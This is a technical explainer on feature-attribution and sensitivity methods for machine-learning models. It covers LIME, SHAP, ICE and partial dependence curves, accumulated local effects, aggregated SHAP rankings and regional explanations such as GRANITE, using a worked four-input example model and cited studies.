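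They ran the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of the input instead of using the two-matrix design. They then converted its output from probabilities to log-odds and fitted a polynomial to the result. This technique, polynomial chaos, builds the polynomial from terms that are uncorrelated under the chosen input distribution. The polynomial's variance is therefore the sum of its terms' variances, and the Sobol' indices can be calculated from the fitted coefficients without running the classifier again.

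Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. The remaining 35% came from interactions, mostly those involving tilt, whose total index was about 69%. Three inputs give only seven terms, so the analysis shows which inputs interact, unlike the 121-region heat maps. In a second test, on photographs of a car emblem at different angles and light levels, the largest term was the interaction between rotation and brightness, at 40%, which testing the two inputs separately would have missed.

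De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, propose a method for clinical prediction models that works the other way round. They put one value from the case into every member of the training set and leave the other features alone. The score is the change in the probability density of the case's own prediction, y*:

δᵢ = p(y* | Xᵢ = xᵢ) − p(y*)

A positive δ-XAI score means that the feature's value makes this prediction more typical. In one simulated example, the model is 1000·X1 + 50·X2 + 50·X3 with standard normal features, and it predicts 100 for the case (0, 0, 2). The SHAP value of X1 is 0 because X1 is at its average. But δ-XAI ranks X1 first, since fixing it at 0 removes most of the spread in the outputs and makes outputs near 100 about five times as likely. A doctor may well want to know that a patient's risk is ordinary because an influential feature has an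 ordinary value.

Like the δ measure it is based on, the method misses the effect of X2 in the four-input model. X2 scores zero in every case, however much switching it would change the prediction. De Carlo and colleagues tested the method only on simulated linear models, which have no interactions, and not on patients.

### LIME

A better-known method, LIME, fits a simple model to the altered copies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain how a classifier labels a text, LIME makes copies with random words missing, runs the classifier on each and fits a linear regression that predicts the scores from the words present. Copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a copy z is

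π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the case x and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. The regression coefficients are the explanation, usually limited to a few words. For images, LIME hides patches of similar pixels instead of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have shown that the classifier relied on header words.

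The choice of σ can change the answer completely. Suppose an analyst draws cases from the population of the four-input model, weights them by their distance from x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2) and fits a linear regression. With enough cases, the coefficients are:

| Kernel width σ | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the gradient) | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
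| 5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a narrow width, nearly all the weight falls on cases where X2 is +1, as in x, and the slope for X1 is 3. A wider neighbourhood also includes cases where X2 is −1 and the slope is −3, and the two slopes cancel. X1 ranks first at a width of 1, second at 2 and third at 5.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved a similar result for the standard LIME software for tables. By default, the software divides each feature's range into four bins and measures distance by counting the features that fall into a different bin from the case. As the neighbourhood widens, a feature's coefficient approaches 4/3 times the difference between the mean prediction for samples in the same bin as the case and the mean prediction for all samples. Apart from the factor of 4/3, this is a main effect averaged over a bin,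 so a wide enough neighbourhood turns LIME into a global method.

Intermediate widths also cause problems. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed that some widths can reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on data about 1,000 German credit applicants and computed LIME coefficients at one width and again at half that width. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature that counted in an applicant's favour in one explanation could count against them in the other.

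There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small one where the model is strongly non-linear, but notes that the analyst often doesn't know the model's shape. A very small width also gives most copies almost no weight, so stable coefficients require many more copies. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list unstable explanations and poorly chosen neighbourhoods among the main problems that LIME's many variants try to solve. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes the width, the distance measure and the way of altering the case as hard to tune. Settings also vary in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 copies per case and a fixed width of 0.1, whereas the standard software uses 5,000 copies and a width that increases with the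 number of features.

### Credit for features that the model did not use

SHAP has no width to set. Its masked values come from the whole reference population, however far those cases are from the one to be explained. Amoukou and Brunel use a model with a switch to show what follows from this:

f = X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0

f = X3 + X4 if X6 > 0

All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In one case, X1 = 0.2, X3 = 0.8, X6 = −0.5 and the other features are 0. The model uses the first branch and predicts 0.2. As long as X6 stays negative, changing X3 does not affect the prediction.

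The SHAP value of X3 is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed. In half of these orders, X3 comes after X6, when the first branch is already certain, so it adds nothing. In the other half, X6 is still masked, so the second branch has a probability of 1/2 and revealing X3 adds 0.4. The average is 0.2. By the same reasoning, the value of X1 is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. X6 receives −0.15, and the three values sum to the prediction. X3, which the model did not use in this case, therefore scores higher than the feature that determined the output.

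Amoukou and Brunel's theorem generalises the example to models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a different linear formula in each. If the features are independent, a SHAP value is a sum over all the boxes, including those the case is not in. A feature can therefore receive credit even if it has no effect in the case's own box and doesn't help define any box. It must have an effect in some other box, because a feature that the model never uses gets a SHAP value of zero. Amoukou and Brunel extend the conclusion to neural networks with piecewise linear activations, but the regions of such networks are generally not boxes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

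They also measured how often each method's top-ranked features were the ones in use, leaving out the switch. The model above uses two features at a time, and 41% of SHAP's top two features were correct, compared with 53% of LIME's. The SHAP figure is surprisingly low. By the calculation above, a feature in use scores 3/4 of its value and an ignored one scores 1/4 of its value, so exact SHAP values should be right about 80% of the time. The flaw should therefore reverse the ranking in only a minority of cases in this model.

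LIME can in principle avoid the error if its neighbourhood is narrow enough to exclude cases with a positive X6, because the coefficient of X3 is then close to zero. To choose such a width, the analyst would have to know roughly where the switch is. Amoukou and Brunel instead compute global scores separately within regions where the model behaves similarly.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby inputs

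In the four-input model, an input can also have a positive SHAP value when raising it lowers the prediction. If X1 = −0.1 and X2 = −1, the interaction term is again 0.3 and X1 has a SHAP value of +0.15, but the slope for X1 is now −3. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such failures are unavoidable for a broad class of methods.

Their theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's score and wants to choose between two descriptions of the model near x, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. It applies to every attribution method that is linear as well as complete, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

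The theorem also depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a single training example there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

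Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the average of f. Changing f far from x can change the average while leaving f the same near x. So for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both.

This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might not behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could predict which way the output would change, or whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but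 every method was close to guessing on images.

Such misreadings occur in applied work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's estimate of patient survival. Effects that cancel each other out can also produce a value near zero.

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was meant to compare a case with a population, not to describe small changes. In the switching model, the case's high X3 would have been an advantage in the other branch, but its negative X6 took that advantage away. The scores of +0.2 for X3 and −0.15 for X6 reflect both facts, so they are a coherent answer to the question of how this case differs from the population.

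The reply justifies the calculation, but it also implies that the scores don't show which features the model used for this case or what would change its output. The choice of population can help show which features the model used. If the analyst compares the case only with others whose X6 is negative, X1 receives the whole 0.2 and X3 receives nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs to find out how small changes to an input affect the output. In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. If a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this with more than 90% reliability, and the test never gives a false positive.

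## What an average over a dataset shows and hides

An analyst can see how one prediction responds to a feature by rerunning the model with that feature set to many values across its range and the other features fixed. Plotting the results gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Averaging the ICE curves of every case in a dataset gives the partial dependence curve, which describes the feature's effect for the model as a whole.

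In the four-input model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, a case's ICE curve can look very different from the partial dependence curve. For the case x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), the ICE curve of X1 is 3·x1 + 1.4. The slope of this curve is 3 for every case with X2 at +1 and −3 for every case with X2 at −1. The two groups are equally large, so the slopes cancel and the partial dependence curve of X1 is a flat line at 0. Someone relying on that line would expect the prediction for x to stay the same if X1 rose by 1, but it would rise by 3.

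### What averaging removes from the curves

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE plots because the average hides such differences. It offers two variants that make the differences easier to see. In the example, the curves for X1 start at many different heights because X3 and X4 differ between cases. A centred ICE plot shifts the curves so that they all meet at one value of the feature. Centring them at x1 = 0 leaves two crossing lines. A derivative plot shows the slopes of the curves, which here are 3 and −3.

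*From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), uses a model of bike rentals as an example. Averaged over all riders, the model's predictions might show demand rising at noon. But commuters mostly ride at 8 am and 6 pm, and weekend riders around lunchtime, so the average curve fits neither group well. Separate curves for working days and other days show both patterns.

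For independent features, the share of output variance that averaging removes equals the total index minus the first-order index. Let c be one case's values on all features except Xᵢ, so its ICE curve is f(xᵢ, c). The averaged curve at xᵢ is the mean prediction among cases with that value of the feature, E[f | Xᵢ = xᵢ]. Its variance is therefore the first-order index before division by the output variance. The variance along a single ICE curve is Var(f | c), the variance that Xᵢ produces when everything else stays fixed. Averaged over all cases, this is the total index, again before division. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes the two indices as the same formula with the expectation and the variance swapped.

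To see where the gap comes from, subtract from each ICE curve its own mean, and call the result h(xᵢ, c). The average of these shifted curves is the partial dependence curve minus the overall mean f₀. At any value of xᵢ, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

E[h(xᵢ, c)²] = (PD(xᵢ) − f₀)² + Var(h(xᵢ, c))

Here the expectation and variance run over cases c. Averaging both sides over xᵢ turns the left side into the average variance of the ICE curves, and the first term on the right into the variance of the averaged curve. The last term becomes the average spread of the shifted curves around their mean:

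average variance of the curves = variance of the averaged curve + spread between the curves

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the averaged curve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average variance of the curves | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Removed by averaging | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

For X3 and X4 the averaged curve loses nothing, because each case's curve has the same shape. For X1 and X2 it loses everything.

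The figure of 9 is itself an average over very different cases. Herbinger and colleagues compare two scores for a feature in a single prediction: its main effect alone and its main effect plus all its interactions. With independent features, the average squared difference between the two scores equals the gap between the indices. For X1 the difference is 3·x1·x2, so its square is 9·x1², which is 0.09 for x but 36 for a case where X1 is 2. At x, the partial dependence curve therefore misses the entire slope but little of X1's contribution to the current prediction.

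### Measuring each curve before averaging

The simplest remedy is to measure how much each curve varies and then average those measurements. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025), Palar, Saves and colleagues compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and use the mean of these as the feature's importance. They compare it with an older measure, the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve.

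In the four-input model, the older measure gives 0, 0, 1 and 2 for the four features, and the ICE-based measure gives 3, 2.4, 1 and 2. The ICE-based values equal the mean absolute effects from the Morris method because every ICE curve is a straight line and every feature has a standard deviation of 1.

Palar and colleagues start with a similar demonstration, using a function whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. The output is 0.2·x1 − 5·x2, plus 10·x2 whenever x3 is positive. The partial dependence measure ranks x1 first, with 0.12 against 0.00 for x2 and 0.01 for x3, even though x1 accounts for less than 1% of the output's variance. The ICE-based measure gives 0.12 for x1, 2.91 for x2 and 2.51 for x3.

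The measure also ranks x2 above x3, although their total indices are practically equal. Palar and colleagues explain that their measure describes how the output responds under different conditions, whereas the total index describes shares of variance. Arithmetically, the rankings differ because the measure averages standard deviations instead of variances. All curves for x2 vary equally, while those for x3 range from flat to steep, and squaring gives the steep ones more weight. If the measure averaged variances, it would give 25/3 for both inputs and reproduce the total index. Standard deviations have the advantage of being in the units of the output.

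They then applied the measure to three larger problems:

- The Friedman function, a standard test with five inputs, contains one interaction, between x1 and x2. The ICE-based measure exceeded the partial dependence measure for these two inputs (2.42 against 2.18 for both) and matched it exactly for the other three.
- For a wind turbine, the output was the sideways bending moment at the base of the tower. A polynomial fitted to 2,000 simulations explained 97% of the variance in 500 others. Wind speed came first on every measure. The two curve-based measures put wind direction slightly ahead of wave height, but the average SHAP value of wind direction was only about half that of wave height.
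- For the drag on an aircraft wing section, the inputs were the angle of attack and eight numbers that describe the shape, with 6,600 simulated results from 510 shapes. All measures agreed on the top four inputs. But increasing one of the numbers for the lower surface raised the drag at positive angles of attack and reduced it at lower ones, so its averaged curve was nearly flat.

In all three problems, the measures mostly ranked the same inputs highest. The ICE-based measure helped by exposing inputs whose effect changes direction, which an analyst can miss by looking only at the top of a ranking.

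Palar and colleagues also report how much the standard deviations differ between curves, as a sign of interaction. This measure can miss an interaction. In the four-input model, X1 acts only through an interaction, but every curve for X1 has a standard deviation of 3, so the differences are zero. Palar and colleagues found the same problem for x2 in their demonstration and recommend also looking at the curves. Comparing the ICE-based measure with the partial dependence measure is a safer check, because the two are equal if there is no interaction.

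Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of functions that the ICE-based measure is never smaller than the measure based on the average curve. This result holds for any function with finite variance, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations.

They correlate each ICE curve with the partial dependence curve and report how widely the correlations vary, to show whether the averaged curve represents the individual ones. For the turbine, the standard deviation of these correlations was 0.06 for wind speed, so the averaged curve described almost every condition well. It was 0.57 for the angle between wind and platform, but that input hardly affected the bending moment. The measure can't be computed for X1 in the four-input model, because a correlation with a flat line is undefined.

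The ICE-based measure uses the same model runs as a partial dependence curve, so an analyst who already has the curve can compute the measure without further runs. For ranking alone, the total index needs fewer runs: with 1,000 cases and 50 values per curve, it takes about 1,000 for each feature, compared with 50,000 for the ICE-based measure.

### Accumulated local effects

ICE and partial dependence curves share the weakness of marginal masking. To draw the curve for floor area, the analyst combines every home's room count with every floor area, including eight rooms in 30 square metres. Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations by moving each case only a short distance. *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) gives the formula:

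ALEᵢ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xᵢ | Xᵢ = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the lowest observed value of the feature up to x, and the constant centres the curve vertically. In practice, the analyst replaces the derivative with differences between predictions:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, such as 30 to 35 square metres.
2. Take the cases that fall in each interval. Predict the price of each home once at 30 and once at 35 square metres, keeping its own number of rooms.
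3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that it is centred on zero.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), which proposed the method, points out that it is also faster than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve needs one prediction per case for every point on the curve.

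Because accumulated local effects use only nearby cases, they do not mix up the effects of correlated features. For example, a model might be f = X1 − X2, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.9. Cases with a high X1 usually have a high X2, so the mean prediction among cases with a given X1 rises by only 0.1 per unit of X1. The accumulated local effect rises by 1 per unit, which is the coefficient of X1 in the model, because each comparison keeps X2 fixed.

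But accumulated local effects are still averages. In the four-input model, the derivative for X1 is 3·X2, which averages to zero at every value of X1, so the curve is flat. MCML's article recommends plotting the standard deviation of the local effects alongside the curve. This standard deviation is 0 for X4 but 3 everywhere for X1, a sign that X1's flat line describes no actual case.

### From SHAP values to a ranking

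A list of SHAP values for every case is as hard to take in as a plot of every ICE curve, so analysts average the SHAP values too. The ordinary mean is useless in the four-input model because each feature's positive and negative values cancel to 0. Analysts usually average the absolute values instead.

X1 and X2 each have a SHAP value of 1.5·x1·x2, which is half of their interaction. X2 only affects the sign, so the absolute value is 1.5·|x1|. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20 for both X1 and X2. The SHAP value of X3 is always +1 or −1, so its mean absolute value is 1.00. The SHAP value of X4 is 2·x4, so its mean absolute value is 2 × 0.80 = 1.60.

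By this measure X4 is the most important feature. Shapley effects, which divide the output's variance, put X1 and X2 first:

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Shapley effect, times the output variance | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The reversal comes from the order of the steps, not from squaring, since X4 still leads in the middle row. SHAP halves the interaction in each case before squaring, so X1 and X2 each get a quarter of the interaction's variance of 9. Shapley effects halve the variance itself. The other 4.5 is missing from the SHAP shares because X1 and X2 always have identical SHAP values, and a summary that treats each feature separately does not capture that they always push the prediction in the same direction.

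In each case, SHAP values get their meaning from adding up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Averaging absolute values also destroys this property, because values of opposite sign no longer cancel. The mean absolute values add up to 5.0, although the predictions differ from their average by only about 3.0 on average. Unlike a Shapley effect, a mean absolute SHAP value is therefore not a share of any meaningful total. *φ-Table* (2025) adds that the usual ranking gives only magnitudes, not direction, uncertainty or stability.

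Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that averaging absolute values may be an "ad-hoc aggregation", because an analyst could just as well take the largest value or the 95th percentile. They recommend checking the result against an index designed for the whole dataset.

They also describe single-case scores whose plain average is the Shapley effect. These scores apply the Shapley rule to the squared distance between the masked prediction and the average prediction, rather than to the masked prediction itself. For x, the squared distance is 1.7² = 2.89, which divides into 0.325 each for X1 and X2, 1.6 for X3 and 0.64 for X4. Over the whole population, the scores average 4.5, 4.5, 1 and 4, which are the Shapley effects, so an analyst can use the same measure for one case and for the whole population. However, the scores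 do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. A negative score means that the feature brought the prediction closer to the average, from above or below.

None of these summaries describes x. X3 ranks last in every row of the table but has the largest SHAP value for x, 1 out of a total of 1.7. X3 has the largest absolute SHAP value whenever 1.5·|X1| and 2·|X4| are both below 1, which means |X1| < 2/3 and |X4| < 1/2. These conditions have probabilities 0.495 and 0.383, and their product is 0.19, so the feature that ranks last overall ranks first in about 19% of cases.

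### Four summaries of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied what developers learn from different summaries of SHAP values. They trained two models. One used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict a person's risk of death. They ranked the features of each model in four ways:

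- by the mean absolute SHAP value
- by the range, which is the highest SHAP value minus the lowest
- by the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile
- by the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three

Age had the highest mean absolute value in both models. Below it, the rankings depended on the measure used. In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean (0.43) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore matters for a sizeable group, while the red cell count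 may matter only for a few outliers.

The mean can also hide a feature that is decisive for the few people it concerns. Take the rare feature discussed earlier, here called X5, which adds 10 to the prediction in one case out of a thousand. Its SHAP value is 9.99 in those cases and −0.01 in all others, and the mean absolute value is 0.02. The table applies versions of the four summaries to a dataset of 10,000 cases, counting only the top feature instead of the top three because there are so few:

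| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| Range (approximate) | 12 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Typical range | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Cases in which it has the largest score | 32% (tied) | 32% (tied) | 19% | 49% | 0.1% |

X5 shows up only in the range, because no other summary here can be determined by a handful of cases. For the same reason, the range alone is not enough to tell a real effect from a typing error in the data.

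Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers about how they used such tools. All ten relied on the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, and some already knew that it misses rare but influential features. Seven returned for a second interview, in which they saw the standard ranking first and then all four. Each time, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to others and how they would look for faults.

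Five of the seven participants investigated features that the rankings disagreed on. One concluded that outliers had raised capital gain's position in the standard ranking. Another followed up a feature from the top-three ranking and found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and was probably a missing or mistyped value. Participants also became less sure of their first answers. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Several worried about how long it would take to compare four rankings in everyday work.

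Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce overconfidence, and the interviews suggest they succeeded. It is less clear whether participants ended up with a more accurate understanding, because the study did not score their descriptions. All participants also saw the single ranking first, so some of their doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### From the average to one person

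The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about an individual from a statistic about a group. In the four-input model, X3 contributes 1 to the prediction at x and X4 contributes 0.4, so it would be a mistake to conclude that X4 is the main reason for that prediction because it is the most important feature overall. X4 has the largest score in only 49% of cases, so the same reasoning would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

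The same mistake can affect a whole group. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a neural network on the health insurance premiums of 986 people. Age had the largest Shapley effect in the full dataset, but among people aged 30 to 40, organ transplant history had the largest. Age probably mattered less in this group partly because it varies too little within ten years to explain much. But a 35-year-old who asks why her premium is higher than her colleagues' needs the answer for people of her age, and the overall ranking would point her to the wrong feature. The problem is worse when the group is a small minority, because its cases have little influence on the average.

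Two methods can also agree on the average but disagree on single cases. Ferrere and colleagues compared the ranking from their decomposition with rankings from three versions of SHAP on five datasets. They found average rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order, but state that this does not establish that the methods agree on single cases.

Two feature rankings can correlate perfectly even when the explanations behind one of them are wrong for nearly everyone. As an extreme example, if we take a table of SHAP values with one row per person and shuffle each column separately, every feature keeps the same mean absolute value, so the ranking stays the same. But each person's explanation is now assembled from other people's scores.

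The comparison by Ferrere and colleagues contains a milder version of this. Their scores used only main effects, while SHAP values include shares of the interactions. On a bike-rental dataset, one feature, apparently the day of the week, accounted for 1.5% of the total importance under their method and 9.9% under SHAP for the same model. That fits MCML's account of bike rentals, in which the day matters mainly because it changes the effect of the hour. The lowest correlation, 0.76, came from this dataset and model.

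*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested how much information averaging loses about the internal features of a language model. For 100 sentences, it compared SHAP scores with the measured effect of removing each feature. Scores computed for the sentence itself predicted the direction of the effect better than scores averaged over many sentences, even when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. They also seemed better at predicting which effects were largest, but this advantage disappeared under the same restriction. This suggests that a good part of the information that averaging lost was which features were active in each sentence.

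### Where averages are useful

Some questions are about the whole dataset and can't be answered from a single case. An auditor may want to know how heavily a lender's model relies on postcodes, or an insurer may want to know whether the same features drive the premiums in two portfolios. An average also removes some of the sampling error in individual scores.

Averages are also useful for monitoring. Suppose that X2 used to be +1 in half of all cases and is now +1 in three quarters of them. If the analyst recomputes the SHAP values with the new population as the reference, the mean absolute SHAP value rises from 1.20 to 1.50 for X1 and falls from 1.20 to 0.90 for X2. Because the function is the same as before, the analyst can infer from these shifts that the population has changed.

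Analysts also commonly use averages to screen features, dropping those with a low average. This can remove a feature the model relies on, even when the average is exactly zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero in every real case although the model's output for those cases depends on it. This can happen because marginal masking runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the feature's real effect.

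A small example model has two features, each taking the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The second feature always equals the first or is one higher, wrapping from 3 to 0. For combinations that occur in the data, the output is −1 if the first feature is even and +1 if it is odd. For combinations that never occur, the output is +3 if the first feature is even and −3 if it is odd.

In a real case where the first feature is even, revealing that feature first raises the average prediction from 0 to 1, because half of the masked combinations are unreal and give +3. Revealing it last lowers the prediction from 0 to −1. The SHAP value is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, and odd values give 0 in the same way. SHAP gives the second feature all the credit, although the first alone determines the output in every real case.

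Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers combinations of values that do not occur in the data. In the example, this raises the first feature's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 1. They prove that if a feature's average is close to zero after shuffling, the analyst can remove the feature with little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for approximating SHAP values, however rough its approximation. But it again limits only the average effect, so removing X5 could still change the predictions in the rare cases where X5 matters.

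Plotting all the scores shows some of what an average hides. The SHAP software's beeswarm plot has one row per feature, with one dot per case in each row. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low. In the four-input model, the dots for X3 form two clumps, at −1 and +1. The dots for X4 change steadily in colour from left to right, because a higher X4 always means a higher score. The dots for X1 mix both colours on both sides, which shows that the direction of its effect depends on something else. In a large enough dataset, X5 appears as a few isolated dots far to the right.

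Okeson and colleagues gave their participants beeswarm plots and a scatter plot for each feature from the start. Most participants still based their first descriptions on the few features at the top of the standard ranking. With hundreds of features, few people would study every row. A beeswarm plot also doesn't connect the dots that belong to the same case. A reader can see that X3 sometimes scores 1 and that X4 sometimes scores 0.4, but can't see that both scores belong to x unless the analyst marks x's dot in every row.

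## Explanations for groups of similar cases

An analyst can divide the cases into groups and explain each group, rather than explaining the whole population at once or every case separately. The aim is to find a few groups in which one explanation fits nearly every member. In the four-input model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, two groups are enough. Where X2 is +1, the model is 3·X1 + X3 + 2·X4, and where X2 is −1, it is −3·X1 + X3 + 2·X4. The average effect of X1 is zero over the population because the two slopes cancel, but it is 3·x1 in the first group and −3·x1 in the second.

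### Splitting where explanations disagree

GRANITE, the method for which Herbinger and colleagues built their version of the four-input model, looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree. If features are independent and do not interact, main effects, SHAP values and occlusion all give the same scores, so disagreement is a sign of interaction or dependence. For two methods with scores φ and ψ, the squared disagreement in a region is

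R = E[ Σ (φᵢ(x) − ψᵢ(x))² ]

The sum is over the features, and the average is over the cases in the region. Both methods also take their masked values only from that region.

To find interactions, GRANITE compares a feature's main effect with a score that adds all its interactions. With independent features, the average squared difference for one feature is the gap between its total and first-order indices, as the previous section showed for X1. The theorem adds these gaps up:

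R = Var(f) · Σ (Tᵢ − Sᵢ)

A split that brings the explanations of single cases together therefore brings the variance-based rankings together too. With dependent features, the equation can fail, so the two aims can lead to different regions. In the example, X1 and X2 each contribute 9, so R is 18.

GRANITE finds the regions by building a decision tree:

1. Take about 1,000 cases. For each feature, combine every case's value with the other features of every case, and record the predictions.
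2. For each feature, try about 40 thresholds and compute the disagreement on each side.
3. Make the split that leaves the least disagreement.
4. Repeat within each part until the tree reaches its maximum depth, the remaining disagreement is very small, or a further split would leave fewer than 20 cases on one side.
5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that does not reduce the disagreement enough to justify an extra region.

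Only the first step runs the model. With ten features it takes about 10 million predictions.

In the four-input model, splitting on X3 or X4 leaves the disagreement at 18. Splitting X1 at 0 reduces it to about 6.5 in each half, and splitting on X2 removes it completely. For the case x = (0.1, 1, 1, 0.2), the three ways of treating interactions then give the same scores:

| Scores for x | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
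|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, main effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Whole population, SHAP values | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Whole population, all interactions included | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Region X2 = +1, all three methods | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

X2 now scores zero because it never varies within the region. Herbinger and colleagues point out that such a feature is still important because it determines which explanation applies. A list of regional scores is therefore incomplete without the rule that defines the region.

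### How many regions a model needs

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals, using a model with ten features. One tree had three regions. In one of them, early mornings on working days, every feature's curve was flat, which the curves for the whole dataset had not shown. In another test they learned the regions from training data and measured the disagreement that remained on new data:

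| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Importance with marginal and conditional masking | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The last row concerns dependence between features, which splits can also reduce because features that are correlated over the whole dataset may be nearly independent within a region.

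Reductions this large can occur even when a model does not have a few distinct modes. If X2 in the four-input model were normally distributed instead of always +1 or −1, the slope of X1 would change gradually with X2, and there would be no natural groups. Splitting X2 at the best points would still leave only about 36% of the disagreement with two regions, 12% with four and 3.5% with eight, much like the first row of the table. But two cases just on either side of a threshold would receive clearly different explanations, although the model treats them almost identically.

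Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, it produced eight regions with eight curves each, or 64 curves to read. They reduced this to four regions by including two-feature interactions in the explanation and splitting the data only to remove interactions among three or more features. The interaction between one pair of joints had opposite signs in two of these regions.

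### Grouping cases by what the model needs

R-LOCO, the method that Amoukou and Brunel propose after their critique of SHAP and LIME, groups cases by which features help to predict them. It trains one model f on all the features and, for each feature j, another model f₋ⱼ without it. The score of feature j for a case with outcome y is the loss in predictive quality when the feature is left out:

Δⱼ = [(y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f(x))²] / Var(Y)

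Each case now has a list of scores, one per feature. A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar lists and assigns each case the average scores of its cluster.

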